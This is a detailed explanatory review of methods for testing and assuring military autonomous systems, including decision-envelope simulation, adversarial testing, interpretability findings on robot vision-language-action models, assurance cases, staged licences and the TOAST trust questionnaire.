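Test pilots explore an aircraft's physical envelope, the range of speeds, altitudes and manoeuvres it can handle. Sparrow and colleagues want testers to explore a machine's decision envelope as well, roughly the range of situations in which it decides well. They expect most of this testing to happen in simulation, which needs a different kind of realism from a flight simulator. A crude model of the weather may be good enough, but the simulated data must reach the perception software in exactly the format the real sensors produce. The simulation may also have to run much faster than real time to cover enough situations.

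One early tool of this kind is the Range Adversarial Planning Tool, developed at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. It runs the machine's actual decision software in a virtual environment and fits a statistical model to the results. The model estimates performance in conditions between those simulated and identifies where performance changes steeply. If a simulated drone landed safely in a 10-knot crosswind but crashed in a 12-knot one, the tool would propose more runs around those speeds, while keeping some runs elsewhere to check for problems it had missed. Testers use its output to choose live tests, then use the live results to improve the simulation. Haugh and colleagues suggested adding internal instruments to the tool so that testers could learn why the drone crashed, as well as the wind speed at which crashes begin.

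Sparrow and colleagues also want developers to keep detailed logs from the earliest designs. Engineers could then compare a new version with its predecessors without repeating old experiments. Officials would also use the logs when deciding whether to field the system, because a record of failures found and removed is stronger evidence than one successful test at the end.

### Ten challenges and the methods matched to them

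The 2018 review by Haugh and colleagues groups research on these problems into formal methods, internal instruments, adversarial testing and run-time monitoring. Formal methods can prove a property such as "the weapon cannot fire while the turret is rotating", but any later change to the software may invalidate the proof. Run-time monitoring uses a separate program to watch the machine in operation and step in before it does something dangerous. That program would also need testing, and it would need to detect bad decisions as well as dangerous movements. An enemy might learn to trigger it on purpose.

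Haugh and colleagues use the term "cognitive instrumentation" for any measurement of the internal states of the software that makes a system autonomous. They distinguish these measurements from the explanation. A complete record of a neural network's internal values would be too complicated to understand, but a small selection might leave out something important. The right selection also depends on its purpose, because an engineer looking for a fault needs different information from a commander deciding where to send the machine.

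Some designers want machines to report the reasons for their decisions. Haugh and colleagues consider this promising, but testers would still need internal measurements to check that the reports were true.

The review also lists ten recurring challenges that IDA identified for Pentagon training materials. In his October 2019 briefing, Tate matched each one to test methods. In the table, explainable AI means techniques for describing in human terms how a trained model reached its output. Adversarial testing is a deliberate search for failures, and sequential design is a form of sequential testing.

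| Challenge | Familiar methods | Newer methods |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring what happens inside the decision software | Simulation | Explainable AI, internal instruments |
| Linking mission results to particular autonomous functions | Designed experiments, observational studies, surveys, simulation | Explainable AI, internal instruments, adversarial testing, sequential design |
| Comparing the machine's world model with reality | Designed experiments, simulation | Explainable AI, internal instruments |
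| Checking the data used for machine learning | Designed experiments, simulation | Internal instruments, adversarial testing |
| Replacing the operator's common sense about safety | Simulation | Formal methods, explainable AI, internal instruments, adversarial testing, sequential design |
| Finding weaknesses that an enemy could exploit | Designed experiments, simulation | Formal methods, explainable AI, internal instruments, adversarial testing |
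| Anticipating emergent behaviour, which designers neither planned nor predicted | Designed experiments, observational studies, simulation | Formal methods, internal instruments, adversarial testing, sequential design |
| Dealing with changes after fielding | Simulation | Formal methods, adversarial testing, sequential design |
| Working out tactics and training as part of the design | Designed experiments, surveys, simulation | Adversarial testing, sequential design |
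| Measuring operators' trust | Observational studies, surveys, simulation | Explainable AI, internal instruments |

Simulation appears in every row, internal instruments in eight and designed experiments in six, so Tate clearly did not want testers to abandon their existing methods. A match means only that a method could help, and the briefing gives no estimate of how much. It lists formal methods, internal instruments and adversarial testing among the immediate research priorities. It also leaves internal instruments out of the row on changes after fielding, which is a little surprising because Sparrow and colleagues had asked a year earlier what correct learning would look like in an algorithm's internal values. The Defense Acquisition University, which trains the Pentagon's buyers and testers, built an online course around the list in 2019.

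### Showing what a machine will not do

Tate points out that military testing has usually aimed more to establish what a system can do than to confirm what it won't do. The emphasis is reversed for safety-critical equipment, and he puts autonomous systems closer to that group.

Tate and Sparrow explain the difference with a rifle. An army can show that a skilled marksman can hit a six-inch target at 400 metres by having one do it. The rifle's safety certificate means that it won't explode in the user's face, but doesn't cover the risk that the user might shoot a civilian. Armies deal with that risk by screening and training soldiers, without trying to prove that no soldier will ever do it. When a machine decides where to shoot, its designers have to deal with the risk, and testers may have to produce convincing evidence that the designers succeeded.

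No set of tests can prove that something will never happen. Tate and Sparrow therefore borrow a principle from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists should try to refute their theories. They would call a system dependable to the extent that testers had tried as hard as possible to show it was undependable and had failed. They describe current practice as doing the least testing that can support the conclusion that a system meets its threshold.

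An incompetent search also finds nothing, so officials using this standard would have to judge the quality of the search. The standard also sets no stopping point, because it only requires testers to search "as hard as possible". Testers also need to know which failures matter. Haugh and colleagues give the example of a weakness that appears only in heavy rain below −40°C, which an army can accept because those conditions don't occur together.

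Internal instruments could make each test of this kind more informative. Suppose an armed robot holds its fire when a civilian steps in front of a target. It may have recognised the civilian, or it may have lost sight of the target. A black-box test would record a success in either case, but only the first is evidence that the robot avoids shooting civilians.

### The environment as an adversary

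An attack surface is the set of points at which an attacker can get at a system. A conventional weapon with a computer already has one, and Tate argues that autonomy enlarges it because each added technology, such as computer vision or path planning, has new inputs that an attacker can manipulate. He groups the attacks into jamming, which denies the machine information; spoofing, which gives it misleading information; hacking, which takes control of it; and mugging, which threatens it with physical harm. For example, an enemy might repeatedly fly close to a drone to trigger its collision-avoidance routine, a tactic that a human pilot would probably recognize.

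A complicated environment can have similar effects with no enemy present. Dust can hide a road, and a reflection in a puddle can mislead a camera. Tate writes that, for establishing dependability, the environment "might as well be an adversary". Haugh and colleagues describe a way to apply this idea in simulation. One learning program controls the machine's surroundings and tries to defeat it, while the machine learns to cope.

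If weather and enemy action expose the same weaknesses, separate safety and security tests will duplicate work. Tate says in his briefing that a single case for dependability would be easier to make than separate ones for safety, security and reliability, though he acknowledges that he offers no proof.

The comparison is limited because an enemy, unlike the weather, can look for a machine's weak points and exploit them repeatedly, so a failure that would be rare in nature could become common in a war. Some deliberate attacks, however, may be less of a threat than their fame implies. In a well-known experiment, researchers printed a plastic turtle with a pattern that made a vision program classify it as a rifle. RAND, which also does research for the Pentagon, found that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the department's systems than academic research suggests. Testers with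 limited time might reasonably begin with dust, clutter and simple deception.

### Whether good reasons carry over

In his briefing, Tate argues for internal measurement because if a machine behaves well due to sound reasoning, the same reasoning should guide it in untested conditions. For example, a vehicle that stops for trees because it detects a solid obstacle should also stop for a species it has never encountered. If it instead stops because every tree in its tests was darker than the background, it may drive into a pale one.

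This is plausible, but Tate argues for it without testing it in an experiment. Testers can record a machine's reasons only in the situations they test, so they have to assume that it will use the same reasons elsewhere. It might not. For example, a vehicle might detect obstacles by shape in daylight and by heat at night. Sound reasoning also doesn't help if perception fails, for instance because mud covers the lens. Evidence that a machine decides for good reasons could justify fewer test runs in new conditions, but some would still be necessary.

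Bad reasons are more informative because they indicate where the machine will fail. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, found a clear case in vision-language-action models, which are trained to turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. Several of these models succeed more than 90% of the time on a standard set of simulated tasks. Grant and colleagues asked whether the models were finding the object named in the instruction or repeating a movement towards where it had been during training.

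Researchers recorded a model's internal activity during one task, then inserted it while the robot faced a different scene with a different instruction. In 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, a model called π0.5 followed the path from the recorded task. The effect was much weaker in two other models, at 52% and 57%. They also replayed recorded activity on a real robot arm after moving the object 10 to 15 centimetres. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the object's old position, where it closed on empty air or picked up whatever block was there.

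The finding helps explain why such robots fail when someone moves an object slightly, even though the robots can still see it. Other researchers had already discovered those failures by moving the objects. In their tests, two models never succeeded and π0.5 succeeded at most 38% of the time. An ordinary black-box test with better-chosen conditions therefore revealed the problem, and the internal measurements then helped identify its cause. Inserting activity from another task puts a model in an artificial state, so the 99.6% figure doesn't measure how often the robot ignores its surroundings in normal use.

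### Networks without separate stages

The tree example assumes that the vehicle keeps a list of objects and a list of routes, but many neural networks keep neither. Sparrow and colleagues concede in a footnote that some AI approaches, and often people, do not cleanly separate perception, reasoning and selection.

Tate's own briefing includes such a system. PilotNet, an experimental network from the chip company NVIDIA, turns camera images directly into steering commands and has no internal representation of the terrain. Researchers worked out which parts of the image most influenced its steering, and found that it almost ignored the road surface and relied on features that show where the road ends. This helps a tester, who would want to try it on a road with unclear edges. But if PilotNet steered into a tree, there might be no answer to whether it had recognised the tree and planned badly.

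Research on interpreting the neural networks that control robots is recent. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models (2025)* noted that there had been relatively little of it compared with work on vision and language. The studies from 2026 used research robots and simulated household tasks, but the military would face the same problem with any ground robot that used this type of model to follow a soldier's instructions.

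These studies found some structure inside the networks, though it varied between models. Grant and colleagues found that in models with one part for images and language and another for movement, the first tends to select the goal and the second generates the motion. This roughly matches IDA's stages. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (October 2026), Wulff and Cangelosi altered the instructions given to two models and traced where in each network the changes affected the planned movements. In GR00T N1.7, the effect was mainly in certain early layers of the part that generates movement. In π0.5, it was spread over the earliest layers and some later ones. An instrument placed in the right layers for one model could therefore miss much of the effect in the other.

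The measuring methods varied in reliability too. Activation patching replaces the values in one layer with values from another run and measures how the output changes, which is slow because each measurement requires running the model again. Attribution patching estimates the same effects with far less computing. Wulff and Cangelosi found that its estimates closely followed the slower measurements for GR00T N1.7 but not for π0.5. A test team that validated attribution patching on one system would have to validate it again on the next, and perhaps after a major retraining.

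A small change inside a network can also have a large effect on its behavior. When Wulff and Cangelosi reversed directions in the instructions, such as "left" and "right", the effect on GR00T N1.7's output was among the largest they measured, but the overall pattern of its internal activity changed comparatively little. A monitor that detected only large internal changes could miss an order to turn the wrong way. Grant and colleagues found something similar with a simplified record of π0.5's activity, which averaged the values for 50 steps of a planned movement. The record had an error of 5% or less by a standard measure, but when they ran the robot from it, the robot's success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%.

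The military could avoid some of these difficulties by buying machines with separate modules and readable outputs, like those in Uber's car. Haugh and colleagues expected that fielding autonomous systems would often require giving up some performance to make them easier to understand. Even then, testers could read what passes between the modules more easily than what happens inside them. Uber's log recorded every change of label, but not why the software classified a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle.

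## Assurance cases and licences limited to stated conditions

Logs like Uber's help engineers find out why a machine failed. An official deciding whether to field a machine needs logs, test scores and proofs that together justify letting it do a particular job. Since 2016, Tate and colleagues have proposed organising tests around an assurance case, with a licence that permits the machine to work only where the case is strong enough.

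### Trustworthy and assured

In his 2021 paper on trust, Tate calls a system trustworthy to the extent that it meets three conditions:

1. When people use it correctly, it dependably does its job well.
2. When people use it correctly, it dependably avoids doing undesirable things.
3. The people it is meant to work with dependably use it correctly.

The third condition can fail even if the software is excellent. Tate's example is a self-driving car that sometimes needs its driver to act suddenly after hours of boredom. People are very bad at monitoring a task when monitoring is all they have to do. He also cites AI systems for reading medical images, which helped doctors identify cancers in controlled experiments but raised costs without improving detection in clinical practice. In some cases patients did worse overall. One explanation is that people behave differently when they know they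 are in an experiment. Crews in an operational test also know they are being tested, so even a realistic test may overstate how well people will use a machine afterwards.

A trustworthy system is of little use to a commander if nobody can tell that it is trustworthy. Tate compares machine learning today to the early days of civil engineering, when it was often easier to build a bridge than to know how much weight it could support. He therefore calls a system assured only when the relevant authorities have enough justified confidence in its trustworthiness to authorise its use in specified contexts. The confidence required depends on the risks and benefits of each use. A drone could be assured for photographing an empty training range but not for flying over a town.

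### Why developers cannot build in trust

Tate thinks that executives and officials, who often urge developers to "build in" trust when they design AI, misunderstand what trust is. Trust belongs to a person, so a developer can't build it into a machine the way a manufacturer builds durability into a coat. Two people can reasonably trust the same machine to different degrees because they know different things about it and stand to lose different things if it fails. Good design and testing can make a machine trustworthy, but each kind of trust takes further work with the people concerned, often by trial and error.

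Suppose an army wants to use a self-driving supply truck. The commander needs assurance that includes how often the truck completes its route in the expected terrain and weather, and when not to send it. The operator needs to know when to rely on the truck and when to take over, which depends on the controls and training as well as test results. A regulator needs evidence that the truck meets the applicable laws and standards, such as braking distances measured with the software version the army will use. Knowing that the truck completes 99% of its trips would help the commander, but the operator still wouldn't know which trips to interrupt.

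Evidence that persuades one audience can be irrelevant to another. When American Airlines brought the Boeing 737 Max back into service, it publicised that the first flight carried the company's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother. Tate points out that this meant nothing to regulators, although passengers might well have considered it.

Tate makes a similar point about transparency, since an explanation that helps an operator will generally not satisfy a regulator. He would replace general demands for transparency with a list of stakeholders that gives, for each one, the claim they need to believe, the argument for it and the confidence required. He concedes that some writers who talk of building in trust understand these distinctions and mean trustworthiness, so his dispute with them is mostly about words. The dispute has practical consequences if a programme pays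 for a display that explains the machine's decisions and assumes that certification will follow.

### Claim, evidence and argument

The 2016 framework by Tate and colleagues adapts a method from software safety. Engineers in aviation, medicine and civil engineering had found that as software grew more complex, checking whether developers followed the right process was not enough. They began to require a case for each important property of the finished system, made up of a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument connecting the two.

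One of the paper's examples supports the claim that a drone will not crash into obstacles with the lower-level claim that it can detect man-made structures in flight. A complete argument would need further claims, one for each stage at which the vehicle in Tate's tree example could have failed. Writing the argument out also shows that the claim about man-made structures does not cover trees.

Evidence can concern how the developers built the system or what the system does. It includes mathematical proofs, test results, the record of the same software in earlier machines, and experience in similar conditions. In a companion volume, Tate and colleagues explain why the history of a system's repairs matters too. If a repair works without causing new faults, the engineers probably understand their system, whereas a series of failed repairs suggests that they don't. A sensible response to an unplanned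 situation is stronger evidence than success in a mission the testers had planned.

An assurance case needs an argument as well as evidence. In *T&E of Cognitive EW*, a briefing on electronic-warfare systems that use AI to recognise and counter threats, Tate (2020) writes that "a pile of evidence is not an argument." He recommends working backwards from the argument to the evidence it needs, then to the measurements that would supply the evidence, and finally to the instruments and test ranges. For example, to support a claim that a drone estimates its speed correctly in gusts, testers would need to record both its estimates and its true speed. They would therefore need a ground radar at the test range and a way for the drone to transmit its estimates. A team that started with the data it already had might find that no one had measured the true speed.

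Once the authority accepts the cases, it can issue a licence. Tate and colleagues compare this to a driving licence, which permits only some vehicles and purposes. A driving licence rests on evidence, such as a road test, that doesn't prove beyond doubt that the driver is safe. For an autonomous system, the authority would specify the permitted missions and environments and how people and the machine will work together.

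Licences can also widen with experience. The companion volume describes Maryland's rules for new drivers, who may not carry passengers under 18 from outside their immediate family for the first 151 days without a qualified supervisor. They also may not drive alone between midnight and 5 am, with a few exceptions such as travel to work. The provisional period lasts 18 months and starts again after an accident or a driving offence. Tate and colleagues acknowledge an important limit to the comparison, which is that officials and parents learned which restrictions make sense by observing many teenage drivers over a long time, and a new type of drone has no such history.

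### Answer key, grader and score

Before testers can count anything as evidence, they need a way to tell good behaviour from bad, which Tate and colleagues call a normative oracle. It consists of a standard for how the system should behave, a method of comparing its actual behaviour with that standard, and a way of expressing the result. They liken these parts to an answer key, a grader and a score.

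For a drone's airspeed, the answer key might be a band within 3% of the target speed. The grader would be a program that compares the measured speed with that band every second, and the score could be the proportion of the flight spent inside it. Other oracles would need a human expert as the grader. Testers can define an oracle without knowing the best action in advance. For example, choosing a good route through rough ground may be difficult, but any tester can recognise that a robot has got stuck.

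Engineers sometimes build an oracle into the machine as part of a routine that detects and corrects errors during use. That routine then needs its own oracle. Tate and colleagues describe a fault in the Boeing 787 airliner that arose because nobody provided one. The aircraft's transponder broadcasts its position in packets of data, and a check scored whether the boundaries between packets were in the right place. The developers made this check part of a routine for handling misaligned packets, but they set no standard for the routine's performance and did not monitor it during testing. They therefore did not know how often misalignments occurred or how long the system took to recover.

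Counting misaligned packets and timing each recovery, with a limit for both, would have supplied the missing information. Run-time monitors in autonomous systems could create the same problem. A monitor that corrects most errors also hides them from anyone who looks only at the final output, so testers could mistake a system that constantly corrects its own errors for one that rarely makes them.

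### A reference model, a testbed and the machine itself

Tate and colleagues organise testing around three elements. The first is the normative model, a full set of oracles written as executable code where possible. It describes what good behaviour looks like in a given situation and, ideally, can also specify the preferred action. It does not simulate the machine or its surroundings. The second is a software testbed that runs the machine's real code in a virtual or partly virtual environment, where people can play the commander or the enemy. The third is the physical machine running the same code.

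For example, a drone programme's engineers might write the path planner before the software that detects obstacles. The normative model can stand in for the missing software by giving the planner the correct position of every obstacle. If the planner still chooses bad routes, the engineers know that detection errors are not the cause. They later substitute the real detection software and run the same situations again. A fall in the score would point to detection errors, or to a planner that can't cope with them. Finally, the engineers use the oracles to score the drone's behaviour in live flights. Because the standard stays the same throughout, the programme builds up a continuous record of how the drone has improved.

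Tate and colleagues warn that the oracles, simulations and assurance cases can also contain errors and omissions, and that checking them will take considerable effort. They hope programmes will be able to share test equipment that someone has already checked.

### Licensing a drone in stages

Tate and colleagues illustrate a sequence of licences with a reconnaissance drone that plans its own flight path. Strong wind pushes the drone off its path and makes its speed estimates less accurate. Over open ground this may not matter much, but near trees, buildings or utility poles it could cause a collision. The authority would therefore first license the drone for light wind over flat ground. It would then issue one licence for stronger wind and another for flight near obstacles, with neither covering both conditions together, and finally a licence for general use.

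The paper gives the order of the licences but not their terms, so the terms in this table are invented to show how the scheme could work.

| Licence | Claim | Evidence | Grounds for revoking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind up to 10 knots, flat ground | The drone stays within 10 metres of its planned path on at least 99% of flights | 299 flights without a failure, most of them in a simulation checked against live flights | Three failures within 50 flights, or an untested change to the navigation software |
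| Wind up to 25 knots, flat ground | It stays within 30 metres of its path and estimates its speed to within 3% | Flights throughout the range of wind speeds, with radar measuring the drone's true speed | Repeated speed errors above 3%, or a new payload that changes how the drone handles |
| Wind up to 10 knots, obstacles | It detects trees, buildings and poles and plans a path at least 20 metres from them | Flights near each type of obstacle, with logs of where the drone's world model placed it | Discovery of a common obstacle that the drone misses, or a change of camera |
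| General use | It avoids obstacles in wind up to 25 knots | New flights with wind and obstacles together, plus the evidence for the earlier licences | A near-collision caused by wind, or loss of any earlier licence on which the case depends |

The second and third licences were both justified, but together they do not justify the fourth. In light wind, the drone strays up to 10 metres from its planned path, which runs 20 metres from the nearest pole, so it has at least 10 metres to spare. In strong wind, it may stray 30 metres and hit the pole. Testers can find this interaction only by flying the drone near obstacles in strong wind. The engineers might then make the planner leave more room as the wind rises.

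The criteria for revoking a licence should also match its claim. A drone that fails on 1% of flights meets the first claim, so a single failure would be a poor reason to revoke its licence. But it has only about a 1.4% chance of failing three or more times in 50 flights, which makes three failures a reasonable trigger. A serious accident might justify suspending the licence immediately, regardless of the failure count.

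If the drone loses its licence for general use, it may still be able to fly under an earlier one, depending on the fault. A planner that leaves too little room in wind affects only the last licence, but a fault in the navigation software could undermine all four. Because the assurance cases are explicit, officials can look up which ones rely on the faulty part.

Somebody also has to check that the drone stays within its licence. The drone can't do this reliably itself, because strong wind impairs its measurements of speed, so a commander would want a separate wind reading from the ground. Some limits are harder to check than wind speed. For example, people could disagree about whether a village with a few poles counts as flat ground.

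Tate and colleagues would allow an armed service to field a system as soon as it holds a licence for something useful. In their example, a surveillance aircraft meant for all weathers begins with daytime flights in fair weather and light wind. Data from these flights would support applications for wider licences, but the data would mainly cover fair weather, so the programme would still need separate tests in storms. Systems that learn after fielding would also need periodic relicensing.

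The same approach applies to the division of work between people and machines. An authority might license a drone for remote control before it licenses the drone to fly alone. The steps in between may be the hardest to test. Tate and colleagues expect the rules for cooperation to be most complicated in the middle of the range, where operator and machine constantly exchange information and either may take the lead.

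The armed forces already have bodies that could issue some of these licences. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) notes that joint-service groups responsible for the safety of weapons, lasers and software essentially act as certifying bodies. But their work is poorly integrated with system development and other testing, and IDA expects combining them to require a major change of culture.

### Licences that fit the results too well

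A developer who wants a licence has an incentive to leave out unfavourable evidence or describe a weak test as a strong one. If the licence has limits, the developer also has an incentive to choose them after seeing the results.

Suppose a drone has a 10% chance of failing on any flight, whatever the weather. Testers divide the weather into ten types and make ten flights in each. The chance of ten successes in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so on average the drone will have a perfect record in three or four types of weather. The chance that it has a perfect record in at least one is 98.6%. A developer could request a licence for those types alone and present the limit as caution, even though the drone is no more reliable in them than in the others.

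New flights in the chosen weather would expose the mistake. A drone with a 10% failure rate has less than a 5% chance of completing 29 more flights without a failure. Tate and colleagues encourage developers to look for the conditions in which a system is most dependable, so these new flights are an important safeguard, but their framework does not explicitly include them.

IDA's work contains a partial answer. In the sequence that Tate recommended in 2020, the team writes the oracles and outlines the argument before it collects the evidence, so it has to commit in advance to what would count as success. He also lists deliberate, automated searches for failures among the useful tools, which fits the principle he and Sparrow took from Popper. But the last step is to collect evidence and iterate, and each iteration is another chance to adjust the argument to the results. The early commitment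 works best as a safeguard if someone outside the programme keeps the earlier versions of the argument and can ask why the claim changed.

Even an honest argument may be hard to evaluate, and Tate and colleagues admit that testers need better ways to judge how much confidence a mix of proofs, test results and other evidence justifies. For example, a proof might show that a path planner never gets stuck in an endless loop, and flight tests might show that it avoids poles 99% of the time. No standard formula combines these findings into one level of confidence. Four years later, Tate still listed the logic of combining mathematical and experimental evidence as a research priority.

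A licence with limits also works only if someone can identify the conditions in which the system fails. The companion volume contrasts a system that works steadily across a continuous range of wind speeds or temperatures with one that fails 10% of the time for no apparent reason. An authority can keep the first system out of high winds, but no restriction would help with the second. Neural networks that react sharply to small changes in their input may resemble the second system, at least until testers discover what triggers the failures.

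### Requirements too vague for an answer key

An oracle needs a precise standard, but Tate and colleagues say that military requirements are not typically complete, unambiguous and testable enough for a computer to generate oracles from them. The framework therefore depends on an input that most programmes do not have.

Tate and colleagues describe the middle tier of oracles, between the whole mission and the individual component, as both the hardest to create and the most useful for licensing. They use the example of a driverless car. At the top level, oracles can check that the car obeys traffic laws and avoids accidents. At the bottom, engineers can specify the right voltage for each circuit. The middle tier covers how well the car drives, including whether it hesitates too long at a green light, turns left too often at busy times or brakes in a way that makes passengers uncomfortable.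 These qualities are difficult to put into numbers, and some require an expert's opinion.

The proposed remedies include human experts, who can judge behaviour that a program can't, and some oracles that can score a result in hindsight without specifying the right decision beforehand. The companion volume also sets out a six-step process for deriving requirements, which starts with the whole system and works down to the tests for each part. Its main example is a self-driving lorry. In one entry, "arrives on time" is measured as the difference between the predicted and actual arrival times, which a computer can calculate easily. Another entry, that the lorry must "identify suitable route", has no measure.

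Expert graders may disagree, as when two experienced drivers differ over whether a car hesitated too long. A simulation that runs thousands of times a day would also produce far more decisions than experts could watch. A programme could have experts grade a sample and train software to imitate their grades, but it would then have to test that software too.

Requirements also change during development. Tate and colleagues warn that with each change, engineers have to alter the system and then renew every licence whose argument depended on the old design. A programme with many narrow licences would have many arguments to check, although a change might invalidate only a few of them because each licence is narrow.

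### Licensed parts and an unlicensed whole

Testing every new system as a whole would be expensive, so IDA hopes that authorities will be able to combine licences for a system's parts. If a navigation module has been licensed in one drone, authorities could then reuse some of the evidence when they assess the module in another.

If a drone needs all ten of its parts to work, and each works 99% of the time independently of the others, the drone works about 90% of the time. The 90% figure also assumes that each part receives the kind of input it received in its own tests. A path planner tested with perfect maps may do much worse with maps built from real camera images.

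A more serious problem arises when a hazard falls outside every module's licence. The companion volume describes a delivery drone with two licensed modules. One works out where the drone is, and the other plans a path along major roads that avoids stationary obstacles such as trees and wires. Tate and colleagues point out that the drone could still hit a moving car, because neither licence covers moving obstacles. The authority would have to add a requirement to detect and avoid moving cars, or to update the map quickly enough to show them.

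The proposed solution is to record what each part needs from the others and what it supplies. In an illustrative table for the self-driving lorry, the software that detects stop signs finds 99.999% of them at 50 metres. The software that locates each sign exactly needs that detection rate at only 40 metres. The software that decides to stop can tolerate twice the position error that the locating software produces. In the table, the parts therefore meet each other's requirements with a margin, and a program could check hundreds of such connections automatically.

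However, the table is reliable only if its figures are accurate, and that can be hard to establish. Showing a 99.999% detection rate with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 independent trials without a miss. An automatic check also covers only the connections that someone has written down. It would have flagged the risk of a car in the delivery drone's path only if an engineer had already considered obstacles that move.

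IDA does not claim to know how to combine licences for parts of a system into a licence for the whole. According to the 2016 framework, even research on safety, the most advanced part of the field, offered few concrete methods for doing so. In 2020, Tate listed criteria for combining licences among his research priorities. Until such criteria exist, evidence about the parts can help testers decide which tests of the whole system matter most, but it can't replace those tests.

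### What the Pentagon recommended in 2025

Several of these ideas appear in the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025), which covers military systems that act physically on their own and excludes decision aids. Like IDA, it recommends assurance cases built from claims, arguments and evidence, and it advises programmes to develop the case alongside the system. It also recommends looking for "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false, and answering each one. If the claim is that a drone avoids poles, a defeater might be that every pole in the tests was painted white. This addresses the risk of one-sided arguments more directly than the 2016 framework did, although a team must still be willing to look for defeaters that could lose it the licence.

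The guidebook's closest equivalent to a licence is task-based certification. An authority certifies a system for limited operations and specific tasks, then adds tasks as the system improves, much as people earn qualifications during training. It withholds certification for any task for which the system has not proved trustworthy enough. The emphasis differs a little from IDA's, because this certification is organised by task, such as reconnaissance, while IDA's drone keeps the same task and gains permission to do it in harder conditions. The guidebook does call for realistic scenarios with varied environments and threats, and separately advises programmes to document the operating limits that their requirements assume.

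The Department of Defense guidebook recommends setting requirements as measurable goals whenever possible and checking them for contradictions. It also suggests judging machines against the standards that human operators must meet. These standards could provide ready-made criteria for judging performance on some tasks, but the guidebook notes that they may not exist or may not suit a machine, and that some need expert interpretation. It also acknowledges that uncertainty and subjective judgements make it hard to assess how much confidence an assurance case deserves overall. Tate and colleagues had identified much the same problem nine years earlier.

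These similarities do not show that the guidebook's ideas came from IDA. The guidebook cites a 2024 IDA review of software for writing assurance cases and an IDA handbook on validating simulations, but not the 2016 framework or Tate's 2021 paper. For task-based certification, it cites a 2014 article on requirements for information systems. Its sample assurance case comes from a 2021 report by Robin Bloomfield and colleagues, whose earlier work Tate also cited, so the guidebook and Tate's paper may both have drawn on the same safety research.

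The connection is clearer in the vocabulary. The guidebook takes its definitions of "perception", "deciding" and "emergent behavior" from the Defense Acquisition University's online course on testing autonomous systems. Tate described the course's contents together with IDA's framework in his 2019 briefing. IDA also presented its ideas directly to possible users. The Naval Postgraduate School announced a talk to a Navy research group on unmanned vehicles about the second version of the assurance case framework. Other defence researchers have taken up similar methods. Jin and Kapusta (2025), for example, deal with claims-based assurance in their paper on military AI.

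## Measuring operators' trust and reliance

Tate's definition of trustworthiness includes correct use by people, so an assurance case for a machine with an operator also has to cover what the operator does. IDA studies operators mainly with a nine-item questionnaire about trust. Its researchers have had less success connecting the answers to how people use a machine.

### Four things to measure

Trust is an attitude, so testers usually measure it by asking operators about it. Reliance is behaviour that testers can count, such as how often an operator uses a machine's output. Porter and Fealing (2022), in *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, point out that people may rely on a machine they don't trust because they are bored or the job is too strenuous to do alone. Appropriate reliance means using the output when it is likely to be right and overriding it when it is likely to be wrong.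 Team performance is how well the person and the machine do the job together.

These measurements can diverge. Suppose an aid names the type of vehicle in each of 100 images and gets 80 right. Operator A accepts every answer and so gets 80 right. Operator B accepts 70 of the right answers and 5 of the wrong ones, then studies the other 25 images without help and gets 15 (60%) right, for a total of 85. Operator C also accepts 75 answers but can't tell good ones from bad, so 60 of them are right and 15 are wrong. C also gets 15 of the other 25 images right, for a total of 75.

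| | Operator A | Operator B | Operator C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported trust, out of 7 | 6.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Answers accepted | 100 | 75 | 75 |
| Right answers accepted | 80 of 80 | 70 of 80 | 60 of 80 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 0 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Final answers right | 80 | 85 | 75 |

Operator A reports the most trust but does worse than B. B and C report the same trust and accept the same number of the aid's answers, but B gets ten more images right because B knows which answers to doubt. A tester with only a questionnaire would rank A first and see no difference between B and C, and counting accepted answers would not reveal one either.

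Knowing when to override the aid doesn't guarantee a better result either. The aid was right about 10 of the 25 images that B took over, so B has to get more than 10 of them right to beat A. An operator who spotted the aid's mistakes as well as B but was poor at identifying vehicles would have done better to accept all of the aid's answers.

Measuring these differences takes many images. If A and B worked on separate sets, testers would need about 900 images for each of them to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 80% and 85%, at 95% confidence. To measure appropriate reliance, testers must also know which of the aid's answers were wrong, and they can see whether an operator catches mistakes only when the aid makes some. B rejected 15 of the aid's 20 wrong answers, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 51% to 91%.

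The more accurate the aid, the more images testers need to observe its mistakes. If it is right 99% of the time, they need about 2,000 images to observe 20 mistakes. They could plant mistakes instead, but an operator who sees too many will reasonably trust the aid less than its real accuracy warrants. Much of a questionnaire's appeal is that it avoids this work.

IDA has also looked for ways to measure the whole team of people and machines. A 2023 framework by Wilkins, Sparrow and others, in the Test Science Research Document Library, covers the full range of interactions within the team as well as the human-machine interface. The Department of Defense's 2024 manual on testing AI-enabled systems has its own human-machine measures.

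### The Trust of Automated Systems Test

Wojton, Porter and colleagues published IDA's questionnaire, the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST), in the *Journal of Social Psychology* in 2020. They developed it because researchers had no standard way to compare trust in one automated system with trust in another. Operators rate nine statements, and scores run from 1 (least trust) to 7 (most trust). The table lists the statements, with invented reasons a helicopter crew might disagree with each after using a target-cueing aid.

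| Part of the scale | Statement | Why a crew might disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | I understand what the system should do. | Nobody told them whether it marks all vehicles or only hostile ones. |
| Understanding | I understand the system's limitations. | They don't know whether it can find vehicles under trees. |
| Understanding | I understand the system's capabilities. | They don't know its range. |
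| Understanding | I understand how the system executes tasks. | They can't tell whether it looks for heat, shape or movement. |
| Performance | The system helps me achieve my goals. | Its alerts arrive too late to act on. |
| Performance | The system performs consistently. | It marks a truck on one pass and misses it on the next. |
| Performance | The system performs the way it should. | It marks rocks as vehicles. |
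| Performance | I feel comfortable relying on the information that the system provided. | They check every alert by eye. |
| Performance | I am rarely surprised by how the system responds. | Alerts appear when the screen looks empty. |

The division into two parts is based on factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions whose answers tend to rise and fall together. If four questions form one group and the other five form another, the analyst infers that two underlying attitudes, called factors, explain the answers. Wojton and colleagues gave the questionnaire to two independent samples, one of people affiliated with the military and one of civilians, and found the same two factors in both.

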